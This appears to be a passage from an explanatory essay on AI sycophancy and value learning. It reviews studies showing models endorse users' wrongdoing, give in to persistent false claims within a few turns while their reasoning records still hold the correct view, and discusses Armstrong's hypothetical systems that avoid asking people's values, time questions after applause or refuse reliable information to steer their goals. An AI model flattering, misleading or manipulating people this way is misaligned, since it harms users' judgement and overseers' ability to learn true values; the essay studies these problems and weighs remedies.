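The largest late increase in agreement with users' opinions came after the preference stage, when one model's rate rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent during a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. Yang and colleagues also found that the datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy were all collections of example answers. They place more of the responsibility on developers, who choose those examples, than on users.

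These results count against the view that sycophancy would disappear if developers stopped training on people's preferences, because a model can learn to flatter by imitation. They don't contradict the theorem by Lang and colleagues, which is about where training on approval leads if it succeeds completely. They also don't show how large numbers of thumbs-up ratings affect a commercial model.

### How users respond to agreement

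*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The questions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The Decoder describes a writer who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o's answer called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

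In two experiments with 1,605 people in total, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute like these and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In a third experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a supportive or critical chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, the people who got support were more convinced that they were right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively.

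These are mostly stated intentions, but participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who received criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who received support. The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from support and how much from criticism.

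Participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more inclined to come back for similar advice. Training a model on such ratings would make it more supportive and less critical. The ratings don't show whether people wanted to be flattered, however. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people value thinking well of themselves, which fits the experiments on department-store flattery. But participants often called the supportive chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", which sounds more like the singer who wants to improve and believes the compliments. Letting people choose between honesty and flattery in advance, as in the singer's case, would distinguish these two explanations.

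Participants who thought an AI system had written the advice trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it changed their judgement of the dispute just as much.

### Pressure over a long conversation

Agreement can also grow during a conversation. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four recent commercial models against a simulated user who never gave up a mistaken view. A language model played the user and had to make a new argument in one sentence each turn. A conversation ended after 25 turns, or earlier if the model under test asserted the mistaken view without qualification. Half of the 200 starting questions assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and half assumed a stereotype. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model gave in.

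| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

For each model, the figures for false facts include 2 to 8 questions that it got wrong in its first answer. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have biased its own results, though a human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled turns. Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the right-hand columns describe an extreme case. The five-turn figures are more worrying because an ordinary disagreement can easily last that long.

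Some models produce a readable record of their reasoning before each answer. Tang and colleagues analysed cases where a model gave in to the user, and in 50 to 89 per cent of them that record still contained the correct position. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie, but its answer agreed anyway. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model chooses to please the user. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the record may not show what produced the answer. But it does suggest that giving these models more knowledge wouldn't stop them being sycophantic.

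### A system that prefers certain answers

A system might ask people directly what they value instead of relying on ratings. But the answer affects how well the system can expect to do, which gives it a reason to influence the answer or to avoid asking. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the example of a machine that assigns a probability of 0.5 to people valuing cake and 0.5 to people valuing death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it expects people to say "cake" if it asks. Asking would therefore lead it to bake one cake, worth 1. Without asking, it stays uncertain, and causing three deaths has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

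Suppose a system accepts whatever the singer says as the definition of her utility function. If she says she wants to believe in her voice, flattery will raise her utility by 0.6. If she says she wants to sing well, lessons will raise it by 0.3. The system does better if she gives the first answer, so it might ask her just after a round of applause. Armstrong lists other methods, including leading questions, ambiguous wording and asking people when they are tired.

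One safeguard is to apply the averaging rule to values, so that the machine can't expect any action, including asking, to shift its probabilities for what people value in a particular direction. This isn't quite enough. Suppose the machine can make either three of an easy item or one of a hard item, and will soon learn which is cake and which is death. A reliable source offers to say whether people value the easy one or the hard one. If the machine expects to hear "the hard one", it will refuse to listen, because listening would lower its expected score from 1.5 to 1. The rule allows this because the machine's average probability for cake is 0.5 whether or not it listens. Armstrong therefore requires the average to stay fixed given any further fact, such as that cake is the easy one.

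*Learning and manipulating learning*, which introduces a 2020 paper on the same problem, calls a learning process unriggable if it obeys the averaging rule. If the process breaks this rule, a system's best policy in some situations is to accept a guaranteed loss on every goal that people might have in order to control which goal it ends up with. The post describes a repair, which is to use the answer that people would have given if the system had asked them immediately. For the singer, that is the answer she would have given before the applause.

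But an example from a commenter on the post shows a limit of this approach. Suppose the system's goal is to maximise how much its teacher smiles, and nothing it does can change that goal. The learning process is unriggable, but the system still has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. Preferences over beliefs create the same problem. Even if the system has learned without rigging the process that the singer's w is 0.2, flattery still scores higher than lessons. Unriggability stops the system from influencing what it learns about her values, but when she values holding certain beliefs, the system can still manipulate those beliefs to satisfy her values.

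### Always telling the truth

The simplest remedy, making the system tell people everything relevant that it knows, fails for someone watching a murder mystery, because the system would name the killer in the opening scene.

The singer's utility rises in a straight line with her credence, so by the averaging rule an honest verdict leaves her expected utility unchanged. She only misses the gain she would get from being deceived. If her utility curved like the hopeful job applicant's, an honest verdict would lower it slightly in expectation.

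The religious believer who does not want to hear sceptical arguments is harder to judge. The believer has a credence of 0.99 that the deity exists, and so should expect to lose very little by hearing them. But if there is no deity, a system that insists on presenting the arguments may destroy a belief that the believer values and never agreed to put at risk.

A more moderate rule would be to say nothing false and answer questions truthfully. This would protect the viewer and the believer as long as they don't ask, but not the singer, because the system could praise the four bars she sang well and leave out the rest. To prevent this, the rule would also have to forbid choosing true statements for their effect on her opinion of herself, and that is much harder to check than whether a statement is true.

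### What a better-informed person would want

Another approach is to do what people would want if they knew all the facts. Taken literally, this fails for the viewer, as it did for the woman offered the genetic test, because the informed version of each already has the information. The usual fix is to ask what the informed person would want for their uninformed self. The informed viewer would presumably advise the system to withhold the information.

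This helps the singer who wants only to sing well. Her informed version knows the compliments were empty and asks for lessons, which corrects the mistake in her ratings. It doesn't help if her w is 0.2, because she can learn everything about her voice without changing how much she values skill compared with belief. Her informed version would then advise the system to keep flattering her.

What the informed version of a believer would advise depends on what the faith was for. If there is no deity, the informed version no longer believes. That person may be glad to know the truth, may look elsewhere for the sense of purpose that faith provided, or may envy the believer and ask the system to say nothing. The believer can't easily predict which, having never lived without the faith. The advice may also depend on whether the informed version lost the faith through patient argument or through a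 shock, and full information doesn't determine which to imagine.

Following people's meta-preferences raises a different difficulty, because these may not favour accurate beliefs. The singer may wish that she needed less praise. If the system respects this by treating her w as 0.6 instead of 0.2, flattery gains only 0.24 and lessons become the better option. But she may have no such wish, since most of Jettinghoff's participants approved of some bias. The believer may want a stronger faith, in which case the system would hide sceptical arguments. The viewer's meta-preferences add nothing, since she is happy to be someone who enjoys suspense.

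Flattery can also keep this remedy from working. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, many people mistook support for objectivity, and someone who thinks they are getting honest advice has no reason to wish they were less susceptible to flattery.

### Leaving beliefs alone

A system can't entirely avoid influencing beliefs. A ban on influence would rule out lessons as well as flattery, because lessons also raise the singer's credence. Even silence can be informative. If an assistant will explain why the maid is innocent but won't discuss the butler, the viewer will soon suspect the butler.

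Removing the reward for changing beliefs makes more sense. The system could score the singer's belief as if her credence were always what honest evidence supports. It would then gain nothing from flattery but still gain 0.3 from lessons. This resembles the repair that uses the answer people would have given at the start, and Armstrong's proposal for an "indifferent" machine that gains nothing by encouraging or resisting a change in its own values.

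Someone would have to decide what the evidence supports about the believer's deity. If the scoring used the believer's own view of the evidence, it would leave the faith intact, but the same rule would count the singer's inflated credence as honest.

The viewer does badly under this rule. Her state of knowledge no longer affects the score, so the system has no reason to hide the killer's name if she asks for a list of the cast and their roles. The rule ignores her wish for suspense as well as the singer's wish for confidence, because both are preferences over beliefs.

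Under the role norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, an assistant could treat the viewer and the singer differently for a reason that doesn't depend on how strongly either feels. The viewer can ask the assistant to keep the killer's name from her, remember that she asked, and still enjoy the film. The believer can ask it not to raise sceptical arguments, though its silence then shouldn't count as evidence for the faith. If the singer asks it to tell her she has a beautiful voice, she will know why it is saying so, and her credence will stay at 0.3. To give her the belief, the assistant would also have to make her forget she had asked.
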